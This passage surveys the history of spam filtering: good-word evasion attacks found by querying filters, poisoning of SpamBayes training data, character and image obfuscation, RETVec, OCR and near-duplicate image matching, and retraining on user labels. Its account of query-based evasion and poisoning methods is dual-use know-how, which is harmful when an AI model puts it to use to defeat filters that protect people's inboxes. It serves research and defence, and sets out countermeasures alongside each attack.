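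The success of dictionary words against SpamBayes contradicts Graham-Cumming's 0.04% figure. Wittel and Wu attributed this to differences in the training mail or in how the filters calculate their scores. Graham-Cumming pointed to a criticism that their test messages had very few headers. This is a serious objection because headers are often enough to identify spam, whatever the body contains. The experiment shows that dictionary words could get spam past SpamBayes when the filter had little other evidence, but it probably overstates the danger to a filter that receives complete messages.

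Lowd and Meek published a much larger study in 2005, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from early May 2004. They then worked out how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words made a spam message more likely to be caught. By 2004 so much spam contained them that an average dictionary word had become a sign of spam, as "V1agra" had.

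To choose better words without any feedback, Lowd and Meek looked for ones that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam. They took the ordinary English from news reports, from general collections of written and spoken English, and from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. To find words with feedback, they used a search that works like this:

1. Take one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks.
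2. Change the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time, and submit each version until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by only one word and lie on either side of the threshold.
3. Add each word in the dictionary to the version that the filter only just blocks. Any word that gets it through is a good word.

A longer version of the search also ranks the good words by strength. The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

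| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Most common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Common in English, rare in spam (best source) | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures of 112 and 149 hold only if the spammer happens to pick the best source for his word list, and without feedback he wouldn't know which source that was. News reports gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against logistic regression, where he would have needed 735 words. The reverse was true of Usenet.

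A filter that is more accurate on ordinary mail is not necessarily harder to fool when the spammer can test messages against it. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false positives, but it was much easier to fool because training had given a few words very large weights. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of what the median blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for the strongest word in the naive Bayes filter. When Lowd and Meek retrained the logistic regression filter to keep its weights smaller, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to attack.

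Setting a filter to block less legitimate mail may also make the attack easier. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate messages, a rate that seemed high partly because users had mislabelled some mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable.

These were simulations in which the filter stayed the same through tens of thousands of queries. How many queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million people, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

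They doubted that clever defences would work. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer could hide his good words in real paragraphs found online. The filter could sometimes give a false verdict to confuse him, but he could repeat each test and average the results. The only effective remedy they found was frequent retraining, which turns an overused good word into a neutral or bad one.

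### Poisoning the training data

Retraining a filter on the messages spammers send gives them a way to influence it. If the filter learns from a spam message full of ordinary words, it will rate those words as slightly more likely to indicate spam. A legitimate message that contains many of them may then end up in the junk folder.

In a 2004 experiment included in Graham-Cumming's review of the evidence, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested that filters ignore common words or treat them as neutral, since an attacker can easily guess them.

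Graham-Cumming also tried to poison a filter in the opposite direction, so that it would let more spam through. Many filters divide a word's count in spam by the total number of spam messages, so if an attacker sends a lot of spam containing only meaningless words, every real spam word seems less common. A word that occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and scores .83 in Graham's formula would score .33 after 36,000 of these meaningless messages were added.

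The test used 10,075 of Graham-Cumming's own messages and a filter that retrained on its own classifications. Each decoy had the headers of real spam and a body of eight random letters. Without decoys, the filter caught 99.80% of the spam. After 341,700 decoys, it still caught nearly 97%, and only 101 more spam messages got through, or one for about every 3,400 decoys. Deleting rare words from the database would have stopped the attack. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

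In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a stronger case for concern in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They tried to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail, which a spammer might want because people will turn off a filter that keeps losing their messages. The researchers assumed that the attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over the headers, and that the victim would correctly label every attack message as spam.

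In the broadest attack, each of the attacker's messages contained a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 messages from the TREC 2005 collection, half of them spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training mail, or 101 messages, could make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack worked best with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, which included slang and misspellings that an ordinary dictionary lacks.

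However, the 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages without considering their length. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that when the attacker controlled 2% of the messages, the Usenet version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. An operator could have made this attack much harder by limiting the length of training messages.

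A focused attack is harder to spot. For example, a dishonest contractor might try to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid by sending the client spam that contains the rival's name, its products and other words the bid is likely to use. In one experiment, the attacker sent 300 such messages to a victim whose training set had 5,000 messages. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The experiment used only 20 targets, so that percentage is rough.

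Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected the message if including it caused too many errors on other mail. This identified every dictionary attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack, because a message aimed at a future bid has no visible effect on how the filter classifies mail already in the collection. The second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to allow for the raised scores. Legitimate mail no longer went to the spam folder, but the filter labelled nearly all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail.

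The remedy for good-word attacks therefore creates a new risk for a filter that learns from everything it receives. These experiments show what an attacker could do to SpamBayes in a laboratory, but they don't show that ordinary spammers ever did much of it. Spammers profit mostly from getting messages delivered, and poisoning a filter takes a lot of work before they gain anything.

### A later answer to character tricks

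Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in the world's writing systems, gave spammers far more ways to disguise words. Amadeo (2023), in *Gmail’s AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*, examined a message from his own spam folder with the subject "Check Your Account". The letters looked bold but were mathematical symbols that resemble Latin letters. In the body, the spammer had written "C0NGRATULATIONS" with a zero and replaced many of the spaces with full stops or underscores.

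Google (2023) announced that Gmail was using a new system, RETVec, to deal with such tricks. It converts words into the lists of numbers that a neural network needs as input. Most systems for this purpose rely on a fixed vocabulary of words or pieces of words, so an unusual spelling breaks up into fragments that mean little to the network. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, described a method that needs no vocabulary:

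1. Take up to 16 characters of a word and write each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits. This gives 384 ones and zeros.
2. Pass them through a small network, with about 230,000 adjustable weights, which turns them into 256 numbers.
3. Give these numbers to the classifier in place of the word.

The second step provides most of the resistance to misspelling. The researchers took words from 157 languages and made altered copies by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping characters. They then trained the network to give different versions of the same word similar lists of numbers. A classifier trained on "congratulations" can therefore recognise a misspelling of it that was not in the training data. The network processes only character codes, although Amadeo compared RETVec to software that reads the shapes of letters.

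To test RETVec, Bursztein and colleagues ran three programs that alter characters in a text until the classifier makes a mistake. The attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time when the classifier used RETVec, compared with 71.3% when it used SentencePiece, a widely used system with a fixed vocabulary. The test used news articles, which the classifier had to sort by topic, rather than spam.

Google reported that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. The 38% appears to refer to spam that the old model would have missed. In the test described in the RETVec paper, with false positives held at 0.80%, RETVec caught 38% of that spam, and the overall catch rate rose by about 0.51 percentage points. The old model must therefore have missed about 1.3% of all spam and the new one about 0.8%. This test covered one model within Gmail's filter, on Google's own data.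 Google did not give the underlying rates for the 19.4%, so outsiders cannot tell how many legitimate messages RETVec kept from being marked as spam.

Amadeo's experience fits the claim. Messages like the one he examined regularly reached his inbox in the first half of 2023 but had stopped by the end of the year, though other changes at Gmail could also have caused that.

RETVec can recognise a new misspelling without a new label, rule or weight because its developers anticipated this kind of trick and trained the network on billions of examples of it. This ability is better described as improved reading than as general reasoning. Google also mentioned keyword stuffing among spammers' tricks, but the published tests cover only changes to characters, and RETVec has nothing to repair when spammers add correctly spelled words that are typical of legitimate email.

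Google's researchers stopped maintaining the public version in 2025, according to a notice on Google Research's project page, *RETVec*. It is unclear from the notice whether Gmail still uses RETVec. Spammers still use disguise. The false bank notice of August 2026 used ordinary words and hid the address in its link instead.

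## Image spam and the attempts to read it

Image spam is spam whose sales text is inside a picture. In *Image Spam*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2007) quoted an article that explained the trick: "Computers can't see." A person who opens the message sees an advertisement for pills or shares, but a filter that counts words finds only the harmless text around the picture, or no text at all. This trick, more than any other, should have forced filters to recognize what pictures show.

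### Move and countermove

At first, spammers kept the picture on a website and linked to it in the message. The recipient's mail program then fetched and displayed the picture. Heckerman, who had worked on learned filters at Microsoft since 1997, explained that this saved spammers bandwidth because most recipients never opened the message and so never loaded the picture.

Some of this spam consisted only of a picture inside a link. In 2003 Graham found that his filter could still catch it easily without analysing what the picture showed. The HTML tags that display a picture had high spam probabilities, and so did the picture's address if its domain had appeared in earlier spam. Using a numerical address instead made the spam even easier to catch, because no tokens scored higher than numbers in a link.

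Many providers then blocked most pictures loaded from the web but still displayed those embedded in the message, so spammers embedded theirs. At first they sent the same picture millions of times, and providers responded by matching new pictures against known spam, for example by comparing file checksums.

Changing a single pixel changes a picture's checksum, so spammers began to vary every copy. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes a picture with a block of random pixels in one corner for this purpose, and dates the first trick using animated pictures to August 2006. Some spammers also cut a picture into pieces that the mail program reassembled on the screen.

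In *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues identified 17 ways of varying a picture in spam they had collected between December 2006 and February 2007. Spammers shifted or cropped the picture, scattered dots over it, changed the font or colour of the letters, and drew random lines or polygons behind the text.

### How much image spam there was

IronPort, an email security company, put image spam at 1% of all spam in June 2005 and 12% a year later, according to Internet News' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006). Monthly figures in *The State of Spam* (2007), from the security company Symantec, show the share peaking at nearly 52% in January 2007, then falling to 37% in March, 27% in April and 16% in May. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*, citing a later edition of Symantec's report, put it at 7% by September.

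The height of the peak is uncertain. Exchangepedia's *Symantec’s State of Spam report* (2007), a blogger's summary of an earlier edition, gives a high of 45%, and 30% for the end of January. IBM put the share at more than 40% that winter. IBM also recorded brief returns to 13.5% in October 2008 and 13% in April 2009.

### Reading the words in the picture

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts pictures of text into text. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, proposed running it on attached pictures and giving the words to an ordinary text classifier. They trained a support vector machine on the subject lines and bodies of spam from their own mailboxes and legitimate mail from Enron. A commercial OCR program then extracted the words from the pictures in the test messages.

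With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the classifier missed 36.9% of the spam with pictures when it used only the subject and body, 25.3% when it also used the words from the picture, and 19.0% when it used those words alone. Leaving out the body probably helped because spammers had filled some of it with harmless text. The gains were smaller on a larger public collection of spam, where the corresponding figures were 30.0%, 25.0% and 22.9%.

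OCR errors did little harm. When the researchers transcribed the words by hand, the classifier missed 24.6% of the messages, compared with 25.3% using OCR. In some tests, OCR did slightly better than the perfect copy because it garbled financial words that were also common in Enron's legitimate mail and made the spam look more legitimate.

None of the legitimate messages in the test contained a picture, so the results could not show how often the method would block a scanned letter or an invoice. Fumera and colleagues did not report how long the OCR took. They suggested using it only on messages that faster checks had left undecided, and storing the extracted words so that identical pictures needed reading only once. Storing the words saves no time when every copy of a picture is different.

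Heckerman judged OCR too slow for mail servers and probably not accurate enough against an opponent. Virus Bulletin's *High-speed image part recognition*, a summary of a software vendor's talk, also treats computing power as the most pressing problem. Many administrators had restricted their users' ability to receive messages with pictures. This stops image spam but also keeps people from sending each other photographs.

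### What happens when the spammer distorts the text

Fumera and colleagues had seen no distorted text in spam images but expected spammers to start using it. Spammers can distort text only so far, since the customer has to be able to read the offer. They tried fonts that were hard for OCR software to read and seem to have dropped them because people couldn't read them either.

Other distortions left the text readable for people. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, tested three that were common in real spam, using a plug-in that added 3 points to a message's SpamAssassin score if it found a listed keyword in the picture. A message needed 5 points to count as spam. They attached a clean picture of a stock advertisement to 1,779 real spam messages, then distorted the picture in ten steps:

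- Random colours in the letters and background quickly reduced the number of pictures the plug-in recognised, eventually to none.
- Crooked letters over random shapes worked less well for the spammer. The plug-in still recognised about 66% of the pictures at the strongest setting.
- Thin lines in the background colour, cutting through the letters, had little effect until the distortion passed 80%, but at full strength the plug-in recognised nothing.

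The researchers kept even the strongest distortions readable to people. With all its other checks on, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages when the text in the images was no help.

They also tested the plug-in on real image spam from their own mailboxes, received between July 2006 and February 2007:

| Other checks switched on | Caught without OCR | Caught with OCR |
|---|---|---|
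| Basic rules only | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Basic rules and network checks | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| Basic rules and Bayesian filter | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| All of these | 80.8% | 86.8% |

The network checks included blacklists and shared databases of reported spam. With all the checks switched on, the plug-in recognised about 25% of the messages, but SpamAssassin would have caught three quarters of those without it. The plug-in still helped, because it caught almost a third of the messages that the other checks had missed.

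The 80.8% figure is the best evidence that a filter did not need to analyze the image, but it may be too high. The Bayesian filter learned spam from the researchers' mailboxes and legitimate mail from Enron, so it could have learned differences between the two sources in addition to differences between spam and legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues did not report a false positive rate that would reveal this problem.

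They chose the simplest plug-in to isolate the effect of the distortions. Another plug-in, FuzzyOCR, accepted words that nearly matched a keyword, so it could recognise "st0ck" as "stock". This should have made it more tolerant of OCR errors, but would not have helped when the OCR software found no letters.

### Recognising a picture that has changed slightly

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that looked for near-duplicates of pictures that other checks had already identified as spam, without reading any text in the images. They reasoned that a spammer who wants millions of different pictures will make them from one template, and that the copies must look alike if people are to read them.

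The program described each picture in three ways: the mix of colours (64 numbers), a very coarse greyscale version (16 numbers) and the directions of the edges (36 numbers). For each description, the distance between two pictures X and Y is the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers:

d(X, Y) = |X₁ − Y₁| + … + |Xₙ − Yₙ|

The program then set a limit on how far a new picture could be from each known spam picture and still match it. It measured the distance from the spam picture to each of 100,000 legitimate ones and used the smallest distance as the limit. As an invented example, if the nearest legitimate picture was at a distance of 0.8, a new picture at 0.3 from the spam would match and one at 0.9 would not. The limit was therefore stricter for spam pictures that closely resembled legitimate ones.

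Wang and colleagues gave the program one picture from each batch of spam and tested whether it could find the rest. They used 1,071 spam pictures in 178 batches and measured false positives on 10 million photographs from Flickr.

| Descriptions that must match | Spam pictures caught | Photographs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 96.1% | 17,336 |
| Two of the three | 88.9% | 72 |
| All three | 63.6% | 0 |

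Requiring two matches cut false positives by more than 99% but lowered the spam detection rate by about 7 percentage points. The rule did worst on a group of 240 pictures in which spammers had shifted the text and varied its font and colours, catching only 63.7% of them.

Once a picture was in memory, near-duplicate matching took about 45 milliseconds on an ordinary processor of the time to compute the three descriptions and make the comparisons. An earlier method based on computer vision took 200 to 700 milliseconds. A service receiving 500 million image spam messages a day, each with one picture, would need about 260 such processors for near-duplicate matching and between 1,200 and 4,000 for the older method.

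However, the program could do nothing until another check or a user's report had identified the first picture in a batch. The researchers left out batches with only one picture, so the 88.9% applies only to spam from the same batch as a known picture. They also had too few cut-up pictures to test. Photographs from Flickr are an easy test for false positives because spam pictures consist mostly of text. Company logos, charts and scanned letters would have been harder to tell apart from spam.

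### Judging the file instead of the picture

In 2007, Dredze and colleagues tried an approach that needed even less computation, training fast classifiers on simple properties of the image file, such as whether its actual format matched the one it declared. COMDOM Software's *High Speed Image Part Recognition* (2007), a set of slides promoting a rival method, counts nine such features and criticizes them for describing "envelopes, not their content".

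This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Graham's filter and much of SpamAssassin had also caught image spam by its form. A bigger problem is that file properties are easy to change. A spammer can save the same advertisement in another format or size without making it harder to read, whereas distorting the words to defeat OCR always risks losing customers.

### Why spammers gave up pictures

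Spammers abandoned image spam but kept sending other kinds. Spam made up 69% of the mail Symantec examined in January 2007 and still about 65% in May, while the share of spam that used pictures collapsed. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) describes a move to PDF files, documents and spreadsheets. Symantec also saw spammers return to linked pictures, some on legitimate image-hosting sites. An IBM researcher told ITBusiness.ca that by the second quarter of 2008 image spam had fallen to almost nothing, and messages with little more than a link had taken over.

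One explanation is that better filters made image spam too much trouble to send. Doug Bowers of Symantec told eWeek that the change was "driven by economics", and that how long a spam technique lasted generally depended on how much work it took to get past filters. He was well placed to know, but his company sold filters. The SpamAssassin results complicate his account, because that filter could already catch four fifths of image spam in the months when volumes were reaching their peak. Catching most of it was evidently not enough to deter spammers. Large providers may have improved their defences in early 2007, but the published tests of prototypes don't show whether they did.

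Blocking known spam senders doesn't explain the change well by itself. It should also have reduced text spam from the same machines, yet total spam hardly fell. Symantec's totals, however, excluded mail that providers refused at the network level, so they could have missed part of the effect.

Image spam may also have declined because promoting stocks became less profitable. Pictures suited stock tips, which need no link because the reader can buy the shares through any broker. But Symantec's series doesn't separate spam pictures by what they advertised, so it can't show whether stock promotions declined first. Lower profits also wouldn't explain why spammers went on hiding their text in PDF files.

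Message sizes give Bowers's explanation some support. Symantec found that 84% of image spam was between 10 and 50 kilobytes, according to Help Net Security's *Spam statistics*, while by the following winter 64% of all spam was between 2 and 5 kilobytes. Taking the middle of each range, a spammer could send eight or nine short messages for every picture. If bandwidth was the limit, pictures were worthwhile only while they got through, or sold, eight or nine times as well as text. But spam pictures had always been large, so size can explain the decline only if something else had reduced their advantage. Wang and colleagues also thought that botnets gave spammers plenty of bandwidth.

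IBM saw another wave of image spam in December 2013, this time for medical products. The spammers used each picture unchanged for six days on average, although comparing checksums would have been enough to recognise it. IBM was unsure why the spammers had returned to an old technique, but suggested that they expected filters to be unprepared after its five-year absence.

### Links inside pictures

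QR-code phishing uses a picture to hide a link rather than sales text. A QR code is a square barcode that a phone's camera converts into a web address. A message might tell an employee to scan the code to renew a password, and a filter that checks only written links would have no address to look up.

QR codes should be easier for a filter to read than the image advertisements for stocks sent in 2006. Spammers could distort those advertisements as long as a person could still make out the words, but a phone must be able to decode a QR code, and a filter can run the same kind of software. The filter still has to find the code, which may be inside an attached document, and then judge a web address that may not have been reported yet.

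## The case for retraining: fresh labels and fast updates

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found for good-word attacks was frequent retraining. Many defenders thought retraining would work against any trick. A filter can block a new trick without a description of how it works, provided the filter is automatically retrained on labelled examples before spammers earn much from the trick. If this explains how defenders kept up, a simple classifier should stay accurate with fresh labels and get worse without them.

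### From 20 users to 100,000 volunteers

Microsoft's first spam filter learned from mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, and the company then left it unchanged for many months. This was good enough while spam changed little, and words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained reliable signs of spam for a long time. As more people got filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add, so Microsoft had to train its filters on much more mail and update them frequently.

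By 2007, more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day were each labelling one message they had received as "spam" or "good". A patent by Rounthwaite, Goodman and colleagues (2007), *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, describes the method. The system picks incoming messages at random and asks users called "spam-fighters" to vote on them. Random selection provides legitimate mail as well as spam. A filter needs examples of both, and people have little reason to report legitimate mail. According to a continuation of the patent, which has the same title, a database stores each vote with the message's properties and a summary of its content.

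Training had become fast enough to use all these labels. By 2007 Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour, even though the program might have to adjust hundreds of thousands of weights repeatedly.

### Two ways to update a filter

Hotmail's method is called batch retraining. A typical cycle has four steps:

1. Add the newly labelled messages to the collection and remove the oldest.
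2. Train a new set of weights on the whole collection.
3. Test the new filter on labelled mail that was not used in training.
4. Replace the working filter.

Online learning skips the collection. The working filter adjusts its weights after each labelled message and can then discard the message. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, did this with logistic regression. If the filter gives a message a spam probability of p, the simplest form of the update for each of its tokens is

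new weight = old weight + r × (label − p)

The label is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and r is a small number that sets how fast the filter learns. The weights change a lot after a confident mistake and hardly at all after a nearly correct answer.

Suppose a spam message contains three tokens: "offer" with a weight of 0.5, "meeting" with −1.5, and "fr3e", which is new and has a weight of 0. The total is −1, which gives a spam probability of .27. The filter blocks anything above .5, so the message gets through. A user reports it, and with r = 0.2 each weight rises by 0.2 × (1 − .27), or about 0.15. The table shows what happens if users report two more copies.

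| Copies reported | Weight of "fr3e" | Total | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | .27 |
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.56 | .36 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.18 | .46 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.15 | .54 |

The filter blocks the fourth copy, though it still has no link between "fr3e" and "free". The weight of "meeting" has also risen from −1.5 to −1.12, so the word is now slightly weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. Legitimate messages about meetings will lower that weight again, provided somebody labels them.

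Goodman and Yih's simple filter used only the words in the subject line and headers. On the Enron mail from the TREC spam track, it would have come first on a measure that fixed the false positive rate at 0.1%, and second on overall accuracy.

### Replaying the mail in order

Researchers often test a classifier by shuffling a collection of examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. With email, this overstates how well a filter will classify new mail, because a real filter can learn only from older messages. *Time-Sensitive Sampling for Spam Filtering* (2004) explained that mixing old and new messages makes the training set more likely to contain messages that closely resemble the test messages.

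Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, therefore kept the mail in order. They fed 49,086 messages that one person had received between August 2003 and March 2004, one at a time, to eleven versions of six open-source filters. After a filter classified each message, they gave it the correct label to learn from. The results suggested that filters using only the content of messages could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail.

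TREC used the same procedure on a larger scale. The filter returned a verdict and a score for each message and then received the correct label, which Cormack described as "simulating ideal user feedback". Real users are slower, so the 2006 round added a second test in which labels arrived after a random delay that averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days of mail (Cormack, 2006, *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*).

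The main measure of error was the chance that a filter would give a random spam message a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. The table shows this error for a filter entered by Fidelis Assis, which had the best overall result when labels arrived immediately.

| Collection | Immediate labels | Delayed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Public, English | 0.054% | 0.167% |
| Public, Chinese | 0.004% | 0.067% |
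| Private, "Mr X" | 0.036% | 0.065% |
| Private, "SB" | 0.130% | 0.369% |

A few days' delay in labels made the filter worse on every collection, but the public collections are poor evidence of how fast spam changes. To build the English one, the organisers took legitimate messages from the web, added spam collected in May 2006, and altered the headers so that the spam seemed to have arrived at the same time as the legitimate mail, which made the order of the spam partly artificial. On the private collections, which contained mail that real people had received, the delay multiplied the error by 1.8 and 2.8. But another filter, from the Jozef Stefan Institute, did slightly better on Mr X's mail with delayed labels than with immediate ones.

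By 2007 TREC's organisers had tried old and new learning filters on old and new mail, and the age of the mail made no material difference to the results. Cormack had already concluded from the 2006 round that the new collections were no harder than the old ones and that spammers "have not defeated filters". This seems to conflict with the organisers' other finding, that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

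Both can be true because a filter consists of a learning method and the weights it has learned. A method from 2003 could cope with the spam of 2006 if it had labels from 2006, but its 2003 weights could not have done as well. This result is the best evidence for retraining because it suggests fresh labels could make up for changes in spam, even without a better way of reading the message. Reputation data can't explain the result, since the rules of the 2006 round barred filters from using the network. But every filter had a user who labelled every message correctly, and the spammers weren't writing to get past the filters in the test.

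### How fast filters go stale

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) measured the decay more directly in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* ("ham" is legitimate mail). They divided 160,000 of Mr X's messages into eight periods of about a month and always tested on the latest. They first trained a logistic regression filter on the month before it, then repeated the test with training mail from earlier and earlier months.

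With the most recent training mail, the error was 0.02% on the same measure that TREC used. It rose to between 0.1% and 0.2%, five to ten times as high, when the training mail was six or seven months old. A large provider would certainly notice the difference, but the old filter still ranked at least 998 out of 1,000 pairs of messages correctly, so it remained useful after half a year without updates.

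The researchers also tried replacing only the spam or only the legitimate mail with newer messages, which made the filter worse than leaving both old. The filter had learned to tell old messages from new ones by their dates, time zones and mail server version numbers. If only the spam in the training set was recent, a recent date became a sign of spam. Several SpamBayes users had run into the same problem. When the researchers removed these clues, they could improve the filter by mixing messages of different ages. Fresh labels can therefore do harm if they cover only one kind of mail, which is likely when an operator gets its spam from trap accounts and has no comparable supply of legitimate messages.

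Sullivan had earlier concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth, after applying SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 spam messages and reducing the results to two dimensions. One accounted for 70% of the variation and hardly changed over time, while the other changed but accounted for only 16%. The sample was small, but the conclusion fits the slow decay on Mr X's mail better than one would expect from talk of an arms race.

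More recent evidence comes from phishing links. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained classifiers on web addresses from one year and tested them on addresses from later years. "Concept drift" is a change in the data that makes a trained model less accurate. The table shows the share of phishing addresses detected by one of their classifiers, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote).

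| Year of training data | Same year | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | | 83.1% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | | | 78.4% | 68.9% |

A classifier trained in 2016 missed over 40% of the phishing addresses from 2024, and its false positive rate rose from 10.8% to 19.3%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of time. The same-year results come from shuffled data, which tends to inflate them, and the addresses came from several repositories, so some of the drop may come from differences in how they were collected. Age alone can't explain why the 2016 classifier did better on addresses from 2021 than on those from 2019. The classifier also judges the address without the rest of the message, and the study covers years, whereas a mail provider needs to know what happens over days or weeks.

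Fernando and Komninos also tested a way to delay retraining. Their program measured how closely each address resembled known phishing and legitimate addresses, and overrode the classifier when its result was too inconsistent with those similarities. This raised the 2016 classifier's detection rate on 2024 addresses from 56.9% to 74.1% and cut false positives to 10.3%. However, the program set its limits using a separate set of labelled addresses, so it reduced the need for new labels without removing it.

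### Who supplies the labels?

Real users don't behave like TREC's ideal user. *The War Against Spam*, a report on Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, says that many users seldom or never reported spam. Those who did report only corrected the filter's mistakes, by clicking "Report Spam" on spam in the inbox or "Not Spam" on legitimate messages in the spam folder. Training therefore requires guessing which unreported messages the filter classified correctly.

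Suppose a new campaign puts 10,000 copies of a message in people's inboxes and 3,000 recipients report it. If the program treats unreported copies as legitimate, it will add 3,000 copies to the training data as spam and 7,000 as legitimate mail. Retraining would teach the filter that the message is probably legitimate. Taylor and colleagues warned that this could happen whenever fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam. They considered the problem even worse for legitimate messages in the spam folder, because many users rarely looked there. If nobody notices a false positive, it can enter the next round of training labeled as spam.

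Google used rules of thumb to choose its training messages more carefully. Taylor and colleagues also recommended semi-supervised learning, which combines a small number of labels with many unlabelled messages. In principle, a program could detect that the 10,000 copies are nearly identical and apply the 3,000 reports to all of them. In TREC's delayed test, filters could have learned from messages whose labels had not yet arrived, but Cormack saw little sign that they did.

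Hotmail's random polling avoids the problem of silence, because the volunteer has to answer either way, but it can miss small campaigns. If Hotmail received a billion spam messages a day and spam was 80% of its mail, 100,000 daily labels would cover about one message in 12,500. A campaign of a million messages would get about 80 labels, which should be plenty, but a campaign of 10,000 would probably get one or none. Polling also can't settle what counts as spam when people disagree, and Hotmail's volunteers sometimes gave opposite labels to messages from the same mailing. If only half the readers of a newsletter want it, a shared filter will be wrong for some of them whether it delivers or blocks the newsletter.

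Another way to save labels is to retrain only when necessary. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) tested a group of classifiers on blog spam. The group could detect when its performance might be slipping and retrain itself without anyone labelling more examples, which substantially reduced how often it had to retrain. Researchers have since developed many such detectors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) compares a wide range of them and lists email spam and phishing among the areas where drift makes models less reliable.

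### Votes from the spammer's own accounts

A spammer can also supply labels. Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers used programs to open thousands of accounts at free email services. Each new account required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, so the spammers passed the puzzles to people who solved them for money or without knowing why. The spammers used these accounts to send mail, but anyone with thousands of accounts can also send a campaign to all of them and click "Not Spam" on every copy. This attack is simpler than those in the SpamBayes poisoning experiments, which corrupted the text of the training messages but left their labels correct.

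Random polling makes it expensive for a spammer to sway the labels with his own accounts. Suppose a service has 250 million users and polls 100,000 of them a day, chosen at random. A spammer with 5,000 accounts would get about two votes a day. If he sent a million messages and used both votes on that campaign, the 80 or so honest labels would easily outnumber them. He would need about 200,000 accounts to match those labels. These figures assume that the service polls all its users equally. Hotmail relied on volunteers, so a spammer could have gained a much larger share of the votes by signing up all his accounts. A service that counts every report has to judge which reporters to trust, either by their past record or by having people or language models review their reports.

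Spammers can also use their accounts to test messages, so Google tried to reveal as little as possible. Sorting the spam folder by score would have helped users find legitimate messages near the threshold, but Taylor and colleagues pointed out that it would also have shown spammers how close their messages were to getting through.

### The first wave

A filter can't learn from a trick until somebody has received spam that uses it, so retraining always comes after the first wave. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues showed this lag in a filter with infrequent updates in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected from 1998 to 2010. They turned off blacklists and other outside information and counted how many of each version's content rules matched each message.

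Every version did best on spam from the year before its release, except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compete with. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had written rules for the spam they had seen, and by the time users installed it, many spammers had changed tactics. The number of matching rules doesn't show how much spam a version catches, and the 2007 version also had more rules than most of the others. But Guerra and colleagues got similar results when they compared total scores.

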